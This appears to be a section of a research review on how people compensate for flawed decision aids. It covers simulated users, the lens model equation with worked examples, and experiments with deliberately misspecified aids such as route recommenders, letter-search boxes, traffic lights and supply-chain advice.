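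Sometimes the aid controls the feedback. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that has the right model and chooses which medical tests to show a doctor whose model is wrong. Three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If she sees all three, her expected squared error is 0.2525. If she sees only the second and third, it is 0.0925, so for a single patient the algorithm should hide the most informative test.

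But the doctor learns a test's true weight only by using it. Suppose one use is enough. If she sees all three tests, she makes the large error once and none afterwards. If the algorithm keeps hiding the first test, her error stays at 0.09 for every later patient, and from the third patient onwards her total error is higher than if she had seen all three. An aid that hides what its user would misjudge can therefore keep her from learning to judge it correctly. The result assumes that the algorithm is given both the truth and the doctor's beliefs, which in practice would have to be estimated.

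### Simulated users

The simulated clinician in *2-Step Agent* chooses between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy after seeing one prediction of a patient's survival. The model behind the prediction learned from 1,000 past patients and uses body weight but not the dose. Because the dose is left out, the clinician has to interpret the prediction using a belief about what past patients received. A forecast of two months is a reason for heavy treatment if they received very little, but for palliative care if they received the heaviest doses.

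The clinician knows the form of the equations, updates prior beliefs once by Bayes' rule, and gives the higher dose if the clinician expects it to add more than five months of life. In the simulation, the higher dose actually adds ten months. The researchers made one belief wrong at a time, ran each setting 50 times, and compared survival with and without the prediction.

When the clinician was wrong only about how well the treatment works, the prediction largely corrected the mistake and patients did better. A wrong belief about past doses was more dangerous, because the prediction then surprised the clinician, who explained it partly by revising a correct belief about the treatment. For some starting beliefs, patients did worse than with no prediction. A wrong belief about the outcome's baseline had a similar effect, but it had to be extreme to change the decision.

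With the misspecified model, whose prediction line has to pass through zero, most results barely changed. The exception was that even a moderate mistake about the input variable, here the average weight of past patients, did harm. Clinicians need to know that average to undo the model's error, but they wouldn't need it with a correctly specified model. According to the equations, a correctly specified line predicts about 16 months for an 80 kg patient, whatever the past patients weighed on average. A line through zero predicts about 15.8 months if they averaged 80 kg and 17.7 if they averaged 70 kg. A clinician who wrongly believes the average was 70 kg expects 17.7, sees 15.8, and may conclude that the treatment is weaker than it is.

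The simulation uses synthetic data and covers only a single prediction and linear relationships. It measures how much the aid improves on deciding unaided, not how well users compensate for the model's errors. The researchers accept that people do not reason like the simulated clinician, which reasons perfectly from the beliefs it starts with. Better reasoning therefore could not have prevented the harm. The researchers recommend full documentation and proper training for users, which could correct the beliefs people start with.

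Users may also need to change strategy when an aid becomes more or less reliable. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), a modelling paper from the University of Birmingham, examines information search and decision strategies at different levels of reliability and concludes that it makes sense to adapt them to it. For example, if checking a recommendation takes 2 minutes and following a wrong one loses 10, checking saves time on average only when the aid is wrong more than 20% of the time. Checking every recommendation is therefore sensible with an aid that is right 70% of the time but wastes time with one that is right 95% of the time. This assumes that the user knows the aid's reliability.

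Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, simulate users who have to learn from experience when an automated assistant fails. On each trial, the user has to find a target in an aerial image and asks either the assistant or a human commander for a pointer to it. The assistant answers at once and is right 70% of the time, while the commander takes five seconds and is always right. The assistant is wrong whenever its data are more than 24 hours old or come from a single sensor. Some simulated users see both the age of the data and whether they come from a single sensor, so they could in principle predict every failure. Others see only one of the two.

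The program stores each trial as a set of cues, a choice and a result. On a new trial, it retrieves earlier ones, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar. It averages their search times for each kind of pointer and picks the kind with the shorter expected time. Lebiere and colleagues simulated 20 users in each condition, with 143 trials per user.

Users who saw both facts made 81% of their requests to the commander on trials where the automation would have failed, compared with about 48% for users who saw only one. But users who saw both still chose the automation on about half of the trials where it failed. The information was on their screens, so a better strategy could have avoided this part of the loss.

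The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When Lebiere and colleagues added random failures that cut the automation's reliability from 70% to about 63%, users with both facts turned to the commander on 27% of trials instead of 19%. This rose to 34% when the same number of extra failures fell in the first third of the session. Putting them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. Early failures reduce reliance more because the user has few good experiences to set against them, and a user who then avoids the aid gets less evidence that it has recovered. After unusually good early performance, users relied on the automation more often when it was about to fail.

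### How far people resemble simulated users

A simulation cannot show whether people behave like the simulated user. Lebiere and colleagues developed their model with data from an experiment on 16 people doing the same task, so the model's close match to those people is only weak evidence that it would predict anyone else's behaviour. They offer the effects of early failures as predictions for later experiments to test and leave delayed feedback to future work.

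The evidence is better on whether people can learn which strategy suits their situation, though it comes from a task without a decision aid. In *The environment matters*, Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013) asked 240 people, most of them students, to choose the more profitable of two oil-drilling sites using up to six test results. Participants worked alone or in pairs and learned after each choice whether it was right. In one environment, weighing all the test results gave the right answer 88% of the time, and relying on the best single result did so 62% of the time. In the other environment, these figures were reversed.

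In the first experiment, people improved with practice, averaging 85% in the environment where weighing all the cues worked best and 81% in the one where using a single cue worked best. Of the 20 people working alone in each environment, 16 came to use the best strategy in the former and 12 in the latter. When the researchers allowed for more possible strategies, those counts fell to 10 and 6.

The second experiment switched the environment after 156 choices. The researchers told participants that the search would move to another country, because earlier work had found almost no adaptation without a hint. People working alone who had started in an environment where weighing all the cues worked well averaged 69% after the switch. They would have earned 62% by continuing to weigh all the cues and 88% with the best strategy, so they recovered about a quarter of the difference. None of these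 20 people adopted the single-cue strategy, although seven of the 20 pairs did. When the switch went the other way, 13 of 20 people working alone learned to weigh all the cues.

Kämmer and colleagues note that free test results and the lack of time pressure may have encouraged participants to weigh everything. But participants also got immediate feedback on every choice, which most users of decision aids don't get. When an aid's model goes out of date, its users similarly need to drop a strategy that used to work, often with no sign that anything has changed.

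People can also fall short of an ideal user when the aid's reliability stays the same. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied why people get less than they could from an aid that is right 93% of the time. They compared people's performance with seven statistical models of joint decision-making. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tests aids that are right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more reliable aids improved people's performance, but people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid. They tended to underuse all three, and an aid not much better than a coin toss deserves little weight anyway. A simulation that assumed ideal use would therefore have looked accurate for the 60% aid even though it was badly wrong for the 96% aid.

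## Measuring the split with correlations

When researchers can't work out the best use of an aid, they can use the lens model, an older method from psychology. They record the cues, the person's judgement and the outcome in at least a few dozen cases, then analyse the correlations among them.

### The lens model

The method is named after an image that the perception researcher Egon Brunswik borrowed from his colleague Fritz Heider. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* (2025), a forecaster cannot see tomorrow's weather, so she infers it from cues such as today's temperature and rainfall, which stand between her and the weather like a lens. Each cue correlates to some degree with what she is trying to judge, called the criterion, on one side of the lens, and influences her judgement to some degree on the other. Her achievement is the correlation between her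 judgements and the criterion. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinical psychology. Ten psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. That figure alone doesn't show whether the psychologists used the inkblots badly or the inkblots had little to do with IQ.

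### The equation

The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates those two explanations. The researcher fits two regressions with the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judgement. Each regression leaves a residual, the part that no weighted sum of the cues reproduces. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation as

achievement = *G* · *R*<sub>e</sub> · *R*<sub>s</sub> + *C* · √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²).

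- *R*<sub>e</sub> is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- *R*<sub>s</sub> is the judge's consistency: the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
- *G*, or matching, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does.
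- *C* is the correlation between the two residuals.

Judgements can correlate with outcomes through the cues and through the residuals. The equation has only these two terms because a regression's residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, which makes the cross terms zero.

Suppose an airline dispatcher predicts delays, with *R*<sub>e</sub> = 0.8, *R*<sub>s</sub> = 0.7, *G* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.3. The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The second is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.13. Her achievement is their sum, 0.63, and about a fifth of it comes from knowledge outside the linear model.

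### Matching the terms to the model and the user

*R*<sub>e</sub> is the ceiling on achievement for any aid that adds up the recorded cues. If it is 0.8, no choice of weights will raise the aid's achievement above 0.8, and its designers would need new cues or a different functional form to do better. An aid with the wrong weights falls short of the ceiling. If congestion and weather are independent and matter equally, an aid that leaves out the weather has a *G* of 0.71. A program is perfectly consistent, so its achievement is 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.57.

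*G* and *R*<sub>s</sub> describe the user's strategy. *G* times *R*<sub>e</sub> is the achievement of a program that applies the user's own weights with perfect consistency. For the dispatcher this is 0.72, which is 0.09 higher than her own achievement, even though the program lacks whatever gave her the extra 0.13. Correcting the program's weights would add another 0.08.

A positive *C* means that when a flight is later than the cues predict, the dispatcher's forecast tends to be later too. She may have valid information that the model lacks, perhaps from a phone call to the ground crew. But Karelaia and Hogarth point out that *C* can also differ from zero when people use the cues in a nonlinear way. Suppose storms cause long delays only at congested airports, and the dispatcher knows this. The linear regressions for the delays and for her forecasts both leave out this combination, so their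 residuals correlate even though she used only the recorded cues. The researcher can check for this by adding the product of storm and congestion to both regressions. If *C* drops to about zero, the designers can add her knowledge to the aid using data they already have. If it doesn't, they may need to collect the information she gets from other sources, such as the phone call.

Consistency is ambiguous in a similar way, because acting on unmodelled information lowers *R*<sub>s</sub>. Suppose the ground crew's news is unrelated to the recorded cues and correlates 0.5 with the outcome's residual. A dispatcher who combines it perfectly with the cues has an *R*<sub>s</sub> of 0.94, not 1, and an achievement of 0.85. Training her to be fully consistent would lower her achievement to 0.80.

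A high *G* can also hide an omission. If congestion and weather have a correlation of 0.9, someone who ignores the weather still has a *G* of 0.97, and the omission will start to make their judgments worse only when the two cues become less correlated.

### What lens studies have found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. Mean achievement was 0.55, with *G* at 0.81, *R*<sub>s</sub> at 0.80, *R*<sub>e</sub> at 0.79 and *C* at 0.05. A program that copied the average judge's weights would have scored 0.64. So of the gap between *R*<sub>e</sub> (0.79) and achievement (0.55), roughly 0.15 came from wrong weights and 0.09 from inconsistency, net of any gain from knowledge outside the linear model. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, a smaller review of 1,032 people in 43 tasks, found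 a lower mean achievement of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

The averages for *C* suggest that experts and people who find their own cues have more unmodelled information. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *C* averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people who found their own cues were relying on information that the investigators had left out. But part of the contrast arises because many experimental papers gave no value for *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data.

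Experts did not have higher achievement than novices. Their matching was lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.83, but their tasks were also less predictable. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for task differences, experts matched the environment about as well as novices and applied their policies more consistently.

These estimates need many judgements from each person. The average was 88 judgements per person, but in about a quarter of the tasks the number was 25 or fewer. With 25 judgements and five cues, a person who ignored every cue would still appear to have an *R*<sub>s</sub> of roughly 0.45, because the regression fits some of the noise.

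### Adding the aid to the lens

The same equation can compare a person with an aid. The researcher replaces the outcome with the aid's output, so achievement measures agreement with the aid. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003), Bisantz and Pritchett used the n-system lens model, a version for several judges, to study the detection of aircraft collisions. Their analysis reproduced the main effects of an earlier one and gave more insight into what information people relied on and how displays affected them. It also identified which attributes of people's judgements resembled those of the automated systems and which did not. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model similarly, to test whether language models and organisations weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

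This comparison treats the person and the aid as separate judges, but the user of a decision aid sees its output before deciding. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) sets out a framework for people who judge alongside automation and base their judgments partly on its output. In this kind of hybrid lens model, the aid is both a judge with its own achievement and a cue for the user.

The researcher then compares the achievement of the person unaided, the aid alone and the person aided. The aid that leaves out the weather scores 0.57. If a dispatcher scores 0.50 unaided and 0.68 with the aid, she gains 0.18 over working alone and 0.11 over the aid. The gain of 0.11 is the counterpart of compensation. The terms of the equation can show how she improved on the aid. If her aided *G* is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the aid, she has taken the weather into account.

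When the aid's output is an exact weighted sum of the recorded cues, no regression can show whether a dispatcher who gives congestion a large weight is following the aid or looking at the congestion. Her unaided judgements also help to settle this.

Bass and Pritchett, in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, developed a procedure for tracking how people learn about an automated judge. Participants first judge alone. Next they make a judgement, see the automated one and give a joint answer, and finally they try to predict the automation's judgements. The procedure measures conflict (how far the person and the automation initially disagree), compromise (how far the person moves) and adaptation (whether the person's own judgements change over time). In an air-traffic task, people with higher achievement tended to predict the automation better, but they also overestimated how close their own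 judgements were to the automation's.

In a later test, reported in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett gave some participants information about the automation's judgement strategy, which affected both conflict and compromise. Participants also learned from the automation over time, which is good when its model is sound. But if the model omits the weather, someone who learns to judge as it does may stop checking the weather too, which would be a clear case of model blindness.

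Lens statistics can also help the user directly. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), Seong and Bisantz had people identify aircraft with aids of varying quality. Participants who received lens-model information about the aid performed significantly better than those who did not, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. Seong and Bisantz conclude that people can compensate for a poor aid if they have this information. In the loss decomposition, however, users compensate only if they do better than the aid alone, which is harder than doing better than uninformed users.

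That result fits other research on learning. Karelaia and Hogarth analysed learning studies and found that information about how the cues relate to the outcome helped people improve. They found no evidence that showing people the outcomes or their own cue weights helped.

### Half model, half manager

If a person's residual contains valid information, a formula can extract it. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested this in five business forecasting situations where both managers and a simple database model had made forecasts. They presented a method for isolating the managers' intuition, which in lens-model terms is what remains of a manager's forecast after the researcher removes everything the model's variables could have predicted. This remainder includes noise, but a positive *C* shows that it also contains valid information.

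In all five situations, a combination of model and manager outperformed either alone. The average gain in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* was 0.09 in *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. This was a 16% improvement over the better single input, which must therefore have explained about 56% of the variation. The analyses were cross-validated, so the gain doesn't come just from fitting the combination to the cases used to score it. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a simpler rule that gives model and manager equal weight.

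A forecaster who is worse than the model can still improve it, as the dispatcher does. The best linear model of the cues scores 0.80 and she scores 0.63. The best mixture gives the model about 76% of the weight and her 24%, and scores 0.82. Her weight is positive only because 0.13 of her score comes from outside the linear model, and it would be zero if *C* were zero.

An equal mixture of the two scores 0.79, slightly worse than the model alone, because it includes too much of her inconsistency. Equal weights do better when the two forecasts are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Two forecasts that each score 0.6 reach 0.72 when averaged if their correlation with each other is 0.4, but only 0.62 if it is 0.9. Amin and colleagues find that low overlap also helps people who combine the evidence themselves, even if they count the shared part twice.

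In Blattberg and Hoch's study, however, a formula combined the managers' forecasts with the models'. The result is good evidence that managers knew something the models didn't, and therefore that compensation was possible. It is much weaker evidence that managers would have compensated if they had seen the model's forecast and made the final decision themselves.

### Matching to a similar past case

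The way people make forecasts is one reason to doubt that they would. In *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* (1996), Hoch and Schkade found that forecasters often search their experience for a similar situation and make small adjustments to what happened then. A grocery manager might forecast sales for a promotion by recalling sales from last summer's promotion. They predicted from a theoretical model that this strategy would work reasonably well in highly predictable settings and quite poorly in less predictable ones, and their experiment confirmed both predictions.

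The lens model equation shows why. Suppose the manager finds a past promotion with the same cues and copies its result. On average he weights the cues correctly, so *G* is 1. But he also copies the luck that affected the earlier sales, so his consistency is no higher than the predictability of the environment, and his achievement is *R*<sub>e</sub>². When *R*<sub>e</sub> is 0.95, his achievement is 0.90 and the best linear model's is 0.95. When *R*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, his is 0.25 and the model's is 0.50.

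If everyone forecast this way, *R*<sub>s</sub> would equal *R*<sub>e</sub> in every task. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data the two measures have almost identical averages, 0.80 and 0.79, but their correlation across tasks is only 0.08. The correlation is 0.52 in field studies, so case matching may be more common when people do their usual work than in the laboratory.

Averaging several similar cases cancels some of the luck. With *R*<sub>e</sub> at 0.5, the average of four perfect matches has a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome. Hoch and Schkade found that people forecast significantly better when given a computerised database of past cases together with a simple linear model. The database supports the way people already forecast, and the model adds the consistency they lack.

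### What correlations leave out

A correlation takes no account of constant bias. If an app predicts every delay ten minutes too short, its achievement is the same as that of an unbiased app. A traveller who learns to add ten minutes may avoid most of his loss without changing his achievement at all. For squared error, the relation is

average squared error = (average error)² + (*s*<sub>J</sub> − *r* · *s*<sub>Y</sub>)² + (1 − *r*²) · *s*<sub>Y</sub>²,

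where *r* is achievement and *s*<sub>J</sub> and *s*<sub>Y</sub> are the standard deviations of the judgements and the outcomes. The middle term is the cost of forecasts that vary too much or too little. If delays have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, forecasts have one of 8, and achievement is 0.8, the middle term is zero and the last is 36. A constant error of ten minutes adds 100, for a typical error of 11.7 minutes instead of 6.

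Correlations also ignore how much time each mistake loses. In the route example, the driver who acts on half the radio reports and also overrides at random loses 0.23 minutes more per trip than if he had always complied. Yet the correlation between his overrides and the trips on which he should have overridden is 0.30, which looks like modest skill. Without the random overrides, it would be 0.53. For a driver who always complies, the correlation is undefined because his overrides don't vary, so this measure cannot score the baseline that the loss decomposition uses to define compensation.

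## Experiments that put a known error into the model

When researchers build the aid themselves, they know what it gets wrong. They can calculate in advance how much someone would lose by always following it, and how much of that loss a perfect user could avoid by using the information on the screen. They then only have to measure how real users behave.

### The 2023 route experiments

Parmar and colleagues predicted in 2021 that misspecified models would worsen their users' decisions. *Model Blindness II* (2023) tested this with a route recommender. The first experiment used a recommender misspecified at two levels, and the second added an explanation. The results gave the prediction little support, and participants adapted their strategy to the misspecification.

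If an experiment finds no loss, people may have compensated fully for the model's error. It's also possible that the error was too mild to cause a loss, or that the experiment had too few participants to detect one.

A small experiment can easily miss a real loss, as the route example shows. A driver who always complies with the app loses 1.0 minute a trip. Suppose an experimenter gives one group this app and another group an app without the error, and that people's average times vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With 30 people in each group, the experiment would detect the full one-minute loss only about half the time. If participants recovered half of the loss, it would detect the rest about one time in six. If the two groups had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about a minute either side of zero. Full compensation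 would then be the best guess, but the experimenter couldn't quite rule out that participants had recovered nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the experimenter needs about 64 people per group if it is a full minute and about 250 if it is half a minute.

A large error can also be harmless, because an app that badly misjudges the time saved may still recommend the quicker route. An experimenter can check for this before recruiting anyone by replaying the aid's recommendations and adding up the losses from following them all. The experimenter can also test two levels of misspecification. If someone who always followed the aid would lose much more at the severe level, but the participants don't, a mild error is no longer a good explanation for how little they lose.

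People who compensate fully override the aid mostly where it is wrong, so their choices show the compensation. The adaptation in *Model Blindness II* is therefore better evidence of compensation than the absence of a loss, because people who change strategy in response to an error must have picked up some sign of it. But adaptation doesn't show that they compensated fully. For example, the driver who acts on half the radio reports and also overrides the aid at random has adapted to the roadworks, but he would have done better to follow the aid.

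### Boxes around the wrong letter

People coped less well in a set of visual search experiments. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, showed online workers foggy images with ten letters in each. The workers had to say whether any letter was the target, a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had off-centre crossbars. A simulated machine-learning aid drew a blue box around any letter it classified as the target.

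The researchers planted three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the aid boxed a wrong letter in an image with no target. In a miss, the image had a target but the aid drew no box. In a misplaced box (this report's term), the image had a target but the aid boxed a different letter. The instructions said that the boxes might be wrong, and workers got no feedback on any of the 120 images.

In the second of five experiments, the aid was right on between 50% and 95% of images, and the three kinds of error were equally common. As the aid improved, its users' average accuracy rose from 87% to 97%. Workers in the first experiment, who had no boxes, averaged 80%, less than users of even the worst aid. That difference overstates the aid's benefit, because only the second experiment required workers to have a "master" qualification for consistently good work.

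To find out whether workers compensated for the errors, one has to compare their accuracy with that of plain compliance, which means answering "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" otherwise. Plain compliance also gives the right answer on images with a misplaced box, because those images do contain a target, so with an aid that is right on 80% of images it is correct on 87%. The table adds this calculation to the accuracies that Matzen and colleagues report. The last column comes from their fourth experiment, in which workers without the master qualification saw the same images as the masters.

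| Images on which the aid was right | Plain compliance | Master workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | – |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | – |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | – |

Compared with always complying, the masters scored 20 points more with the worst aid and about the same with the best. Some decline in their gain is inevitable, because a better aid leaves fewer errors to correct. But the share of the available improvement they achieved also fell, from about 60% with the worst aid to about 40% with the aid that was right on 90% of images. The other workers gained 3 points with the 70% aid and nothing with the 80% aid. With the 90% aid, they scored about a point less than if they had always complied, though a gap that small could be chance.

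All ten letters were on the screen, so a perfect user would have made no mistakes, and by the definitions used here the entire loss is strategy-limited. But the loss includes two different failures, which response times help to separate. In the third experiment, some workers saw an aid whose only errors were false alarms, which they could catch by checking the single letter inside the box. Those who got these images wrong answered faster than those who got them right, which suggests that they hadn't looked. Other workers saw an aid whose only errors were misses. They took about as long over their wrong answers as over their right ones, so they had probably searched for the target and failed to find it. An instruction to check every box might fix the failure to look but would do little for the failed searches.

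The aid also seems to have made people worse at searching. Workers without boxes found about 74% of the targets. When the aid missed a target, the masters found it less than 70% of the time at every level of reliability, although they were a more carefully selected group.

When the aid put its box around the wrong letter, careful checking could lower a worker's score. Some workers in the third experiment saw an aid that made only this kind of error, so they could have scored 100% by answering "present" for every box. They averaged between 87% and 94%, which made their compensation negative, at −13 points with the least reliable aid and −6 with the most reliable. A worker who noticed that the boxed letter was wrong but couldn't find the real target would answer "absent" and lose a point that a careless worker gained, because the target was present elsewhere.

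### Do people overlook rare errors?

Matzen and colleagues conclude that people become less likely to notice an aid's errors as those errors become rarer. In the second experiment, masters caught significantly fewer false alarms when the aid was right on 95% of images than when it was right on 50%. These false alarms were easy to catch, so the drop looks like complacency.

The later experiments support the conclusion less well. When every error was of the same kind, the third experiment found a decline in the same direction for false alarms and misses, but reliability had no significant effect overall. When two-thirds of the errors were false alarms and the rest were misses, workers caught 89% of the false alarms with the most reliable aid and 58% with the least reliable. When two-thirds were misses, they found 26% of the missed targets with the most reliable aid and 46% with the least reliable.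 In the fifth experiment, workers were worst at catching false alarms when the aid was least reliable.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that the later experiments used workers without the master qualification, whose scores varied much more. Another is that the aid made few errors. An aid that is right on 95% of 120 images makes two false alarms, so one careless click halves a worker's score on them.

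Workers who read a general warning to look out for the aid's errors caught more of its false alarms and misses than workers instructed only to classify every image correctly. With the 80% aid, 64% of the warned workers' answers to false alarms were right, compared with 33% for the others, and 35% of their answers to misses were right, compared with 20%. Even the warned workers failed to find about two-thirds of the targets that this aid missed.

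Matzen and colleagues also asked workers at the end how often the aid had been right. Among masters whose aid was right half the time, those who guessed its reliability correctly had correctly answered 85% of the images with errors, compared with 67% for those who overestimated it. A more accurate view of the aid may lead to better checking, but the cause could equally run the other way, because someone who overlooks errors will naturally think there were fewer of them.

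### A traffic light as good as a coin toss

In *Defective Still Deflective* (2016), Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues gave people immediate feedback and a much worse aid. Twenty participants read tables of stock levels and expected demand and decided whether to place an order. They had to order if any product was short, which was the case in half the tables. In one set of 30 tables they worked alone. In another, a traffic light beside the table always showed the right decision. In a third, the light was wrong half the time, so it carried no information and was best ignored.

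Participants were right on 92.6% of tables without the light and on 86.5% with the defective light. Accuracy fell most for tables with 12 lines, from 90% to 79%. It fell from 95.7% to 90.5% for tables with two lines and from 93.2% to 90% for those with six.

Participants mostly disregarded the defective light, but they would have done better without it. Their accuracy was 6 points lower than with no light. Always following the light would have given 50% correct answers, and they scored 36.5 points above that, which is 86% of the possible improvement if their unaided accuracy is the ceiling.

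Following the light blindly on only about one table in seven would have been enough to do this much damage, if participants read the rest as accurately as they did unaided. For the longest tables, they would have had to follow it on more than one in four. They also answered about 13% faster than they did without a light, which fits this account, though the experiment can't show that they divided the tables this way.

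The same people also trusted the good light too little. It was never wrong, but they were right on only 95.1% of tables when they had it, so they sometimes overrode correct advice. Much of this may have happened because they didn't know how reliable the light was, rather than because they used poor judgement. Participants who had just used a light that was wrong half the time had good reason to doubt the next one.

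*Misplaced Trust* (2020) measured the effect of wrong advice by looking only at the questions on which the advice was wrong. In a task that involved comparing crowds, people did 36% worse on those questions than people who received no recommendation. Participants who knew a lot about both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most others, but even they tended to follow it. This is strong evidence that wrong recommendations can cause people to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. It doesn't show whether the aid did harm overall, because the aid also helps on the questions it gets right. In a second task, identifying animals, people did 31.3% better with a correct recommendation than with none.

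### An aid that fails after five turns

In practice, a decision aid often works for a while before it goes wrong. Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues recreated this in a supply-chain game in *How Correct and Defect Decision Support Systems Influence Trust, Compliance, and Performance* (2017). Players ran a company for two rounds of 16 turns, ordering supplies and setting budgets for inspecting goods and for production quality. An aid suggested how much to order. In the first round, its suggestions were good throughout for half the players, while for the rest they dropped to about half the right amount after five good turns. Each player got the other version in the second round.

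This error removed almost no information, because a player who knew about it could have doubled every suggestion. Players could also compare the suggestions with the customers' orders, and penalties rose steeply in the turns after an order that was too small.

Players with the defective aid still lost a lot of money. In the first round, the median profit was 11,075 with the sound aid and −29,825 with the defective one. In the second round, it was 11,675 and −10,150, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. By then, players had become more suspicious of the defective aid. They said they had followed it 30% of the time, compared with 56% for the sound one, and they trusted it much less. Neither of these differences had been significant in the first round.

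Different players had the defective aid in the second round, so the results from that round are not good evidence of learning. These players had just spent a round with a sound aid, which gave them a basis for comparison and more familiarity with the game. Only 40 of the 54 people who began finished both rounds, and those who had lost the most may have been the most likely to leave.

The losses also don't show how much players compensated. Measuring that would require knowing how much a player would have lost by accepting every suggestion, but the experiment compares the defective aid with a sound one instead. It does show that 11 turns of bad advice with visible consequences weren't enough for most players to find a correction as simple as doubling.

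### Choosing between conflicting models

A user can sometimes compare an aid's model with the data behind it. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) tested how well 414 participants at the University of Zurich could do this. In each round, participants chose between two investment levels, each recommended by a different adviser. Each adviser had a model of how the investment affected the payoff, and the models disagreed about the roles of two other variables. One of the two models was right in 14 rounds, and both were wrong in another four. Participants knew that one or both advisers could be wrong.

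The participants could open any of 18 charts to check the models. For example, an adviser might claim that the investment affects the payoff only by raising a counter. If that is true, the investment and the payoff should be uncorrelated when the counter is held fixed. A chart that still shows a correlation refutes the model. Nobody explained this reasoning to the participants or told them which charts to open.

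On average, participants chose the right model in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with seven expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen fitted a statistical model that sorts people by the pattern of their choices. They estimate that nearly three-fifths of participants could use every kind of correlation in the charts, about a quarter could use only some kinds, and the rest made no consistent use of the data. Even the best group chose at random about a quarter of the time.

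The estimate for the best group may be slightly high. If 58% of people behaved like that group and everyone else guessed, participants would have been right 72% of the time, almost exactly their actual accuracy. But a quarter of participants supposedly learned something from part of the data, and if they had done better than guessing, overall accuracy would have been higher.

Participants looked for contradictions rather than estimating which investment would pay best. One chart directly showed how the investment related to the payoff, but participants opened it in only 26% of cases and almost never relied on it alone. The median participant opened four charts. When both models were wrong, participants tended to choose the one with fewer contradictions, even though the other might recommend an investment closer to the best one. This habit can lead people to reject the more useful aid, because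 a model with the wrong structure can still give good advice.

Of the participants who couldn't identify the right model, some guessed, and others mostly chose the option with the better worst case. Hardly any chose the model that predicted the best outcome.

Tripling the stakes did not change how often people found the right model. Ambuehl and Thysen explain this inconsistently, attributing the failures to limited motivation in their introduction and to limited ability in their results section. Limited ability fits better, since people should have been more motivated when the best choices were worth three times as much.

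This experiment measures whether people can recognise a wrong model, which is only part of compensating for one. Participants couldn't adjust a recommendation or choose their own investment. The charts also showed the true correlations, without the sampling error that would make a real contradiction harder to see. Under those conditions, many people with little statistical training can tell that a model's structure is wrong. The supply-chain game suggests they may have more trouble correcting the numbers the model produces.

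### Why people cope in some experiments and not in others

Whether participants got feedback doesn't account for the pattern. The participants with the defective traffic light learned after every table whether they had been right, yet they did worse than they had without it. The master workers in the letter search got no feedback, yet they corrected about 60% of the errors that simply following the worst aid would have left. This doesn't show that feedback is unimportant, because the tasks differ in too many other ways and none of these experiments gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another.

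There is better evidence that the effort of checking matters, because two experiments varied it. In the table-reading task, the defective light did the most damage when there were 12 lines to read. In the letter search, workers who saw only one kind of error caught 64% to 78% of false alarms, which meant inspecting one letter, and 37% to 48% of misses, which could mean inspecting all ten. The raw cues were in full view in both tasks, so access to them isn't enough if checking takes time or is difficult. Users are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the work it replaces is tedious, which is also when an aid is most attractive.

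The evidence on the effect of an aid's failure rate is mixed, as the letter search shows, although rare errors are harder to learn from. Researchers have paid less attention to the size of the error. The supply-chain game used only one size, a suggestion about half as large as it should have been. *Model Blindness II* comes closer to testing the effect of size because it used two levels of misspecification. But a small average loss at both levels wouldn't show whether people handled a severe error as well as a mild one, unless following the model exactly lost more at the severe level.

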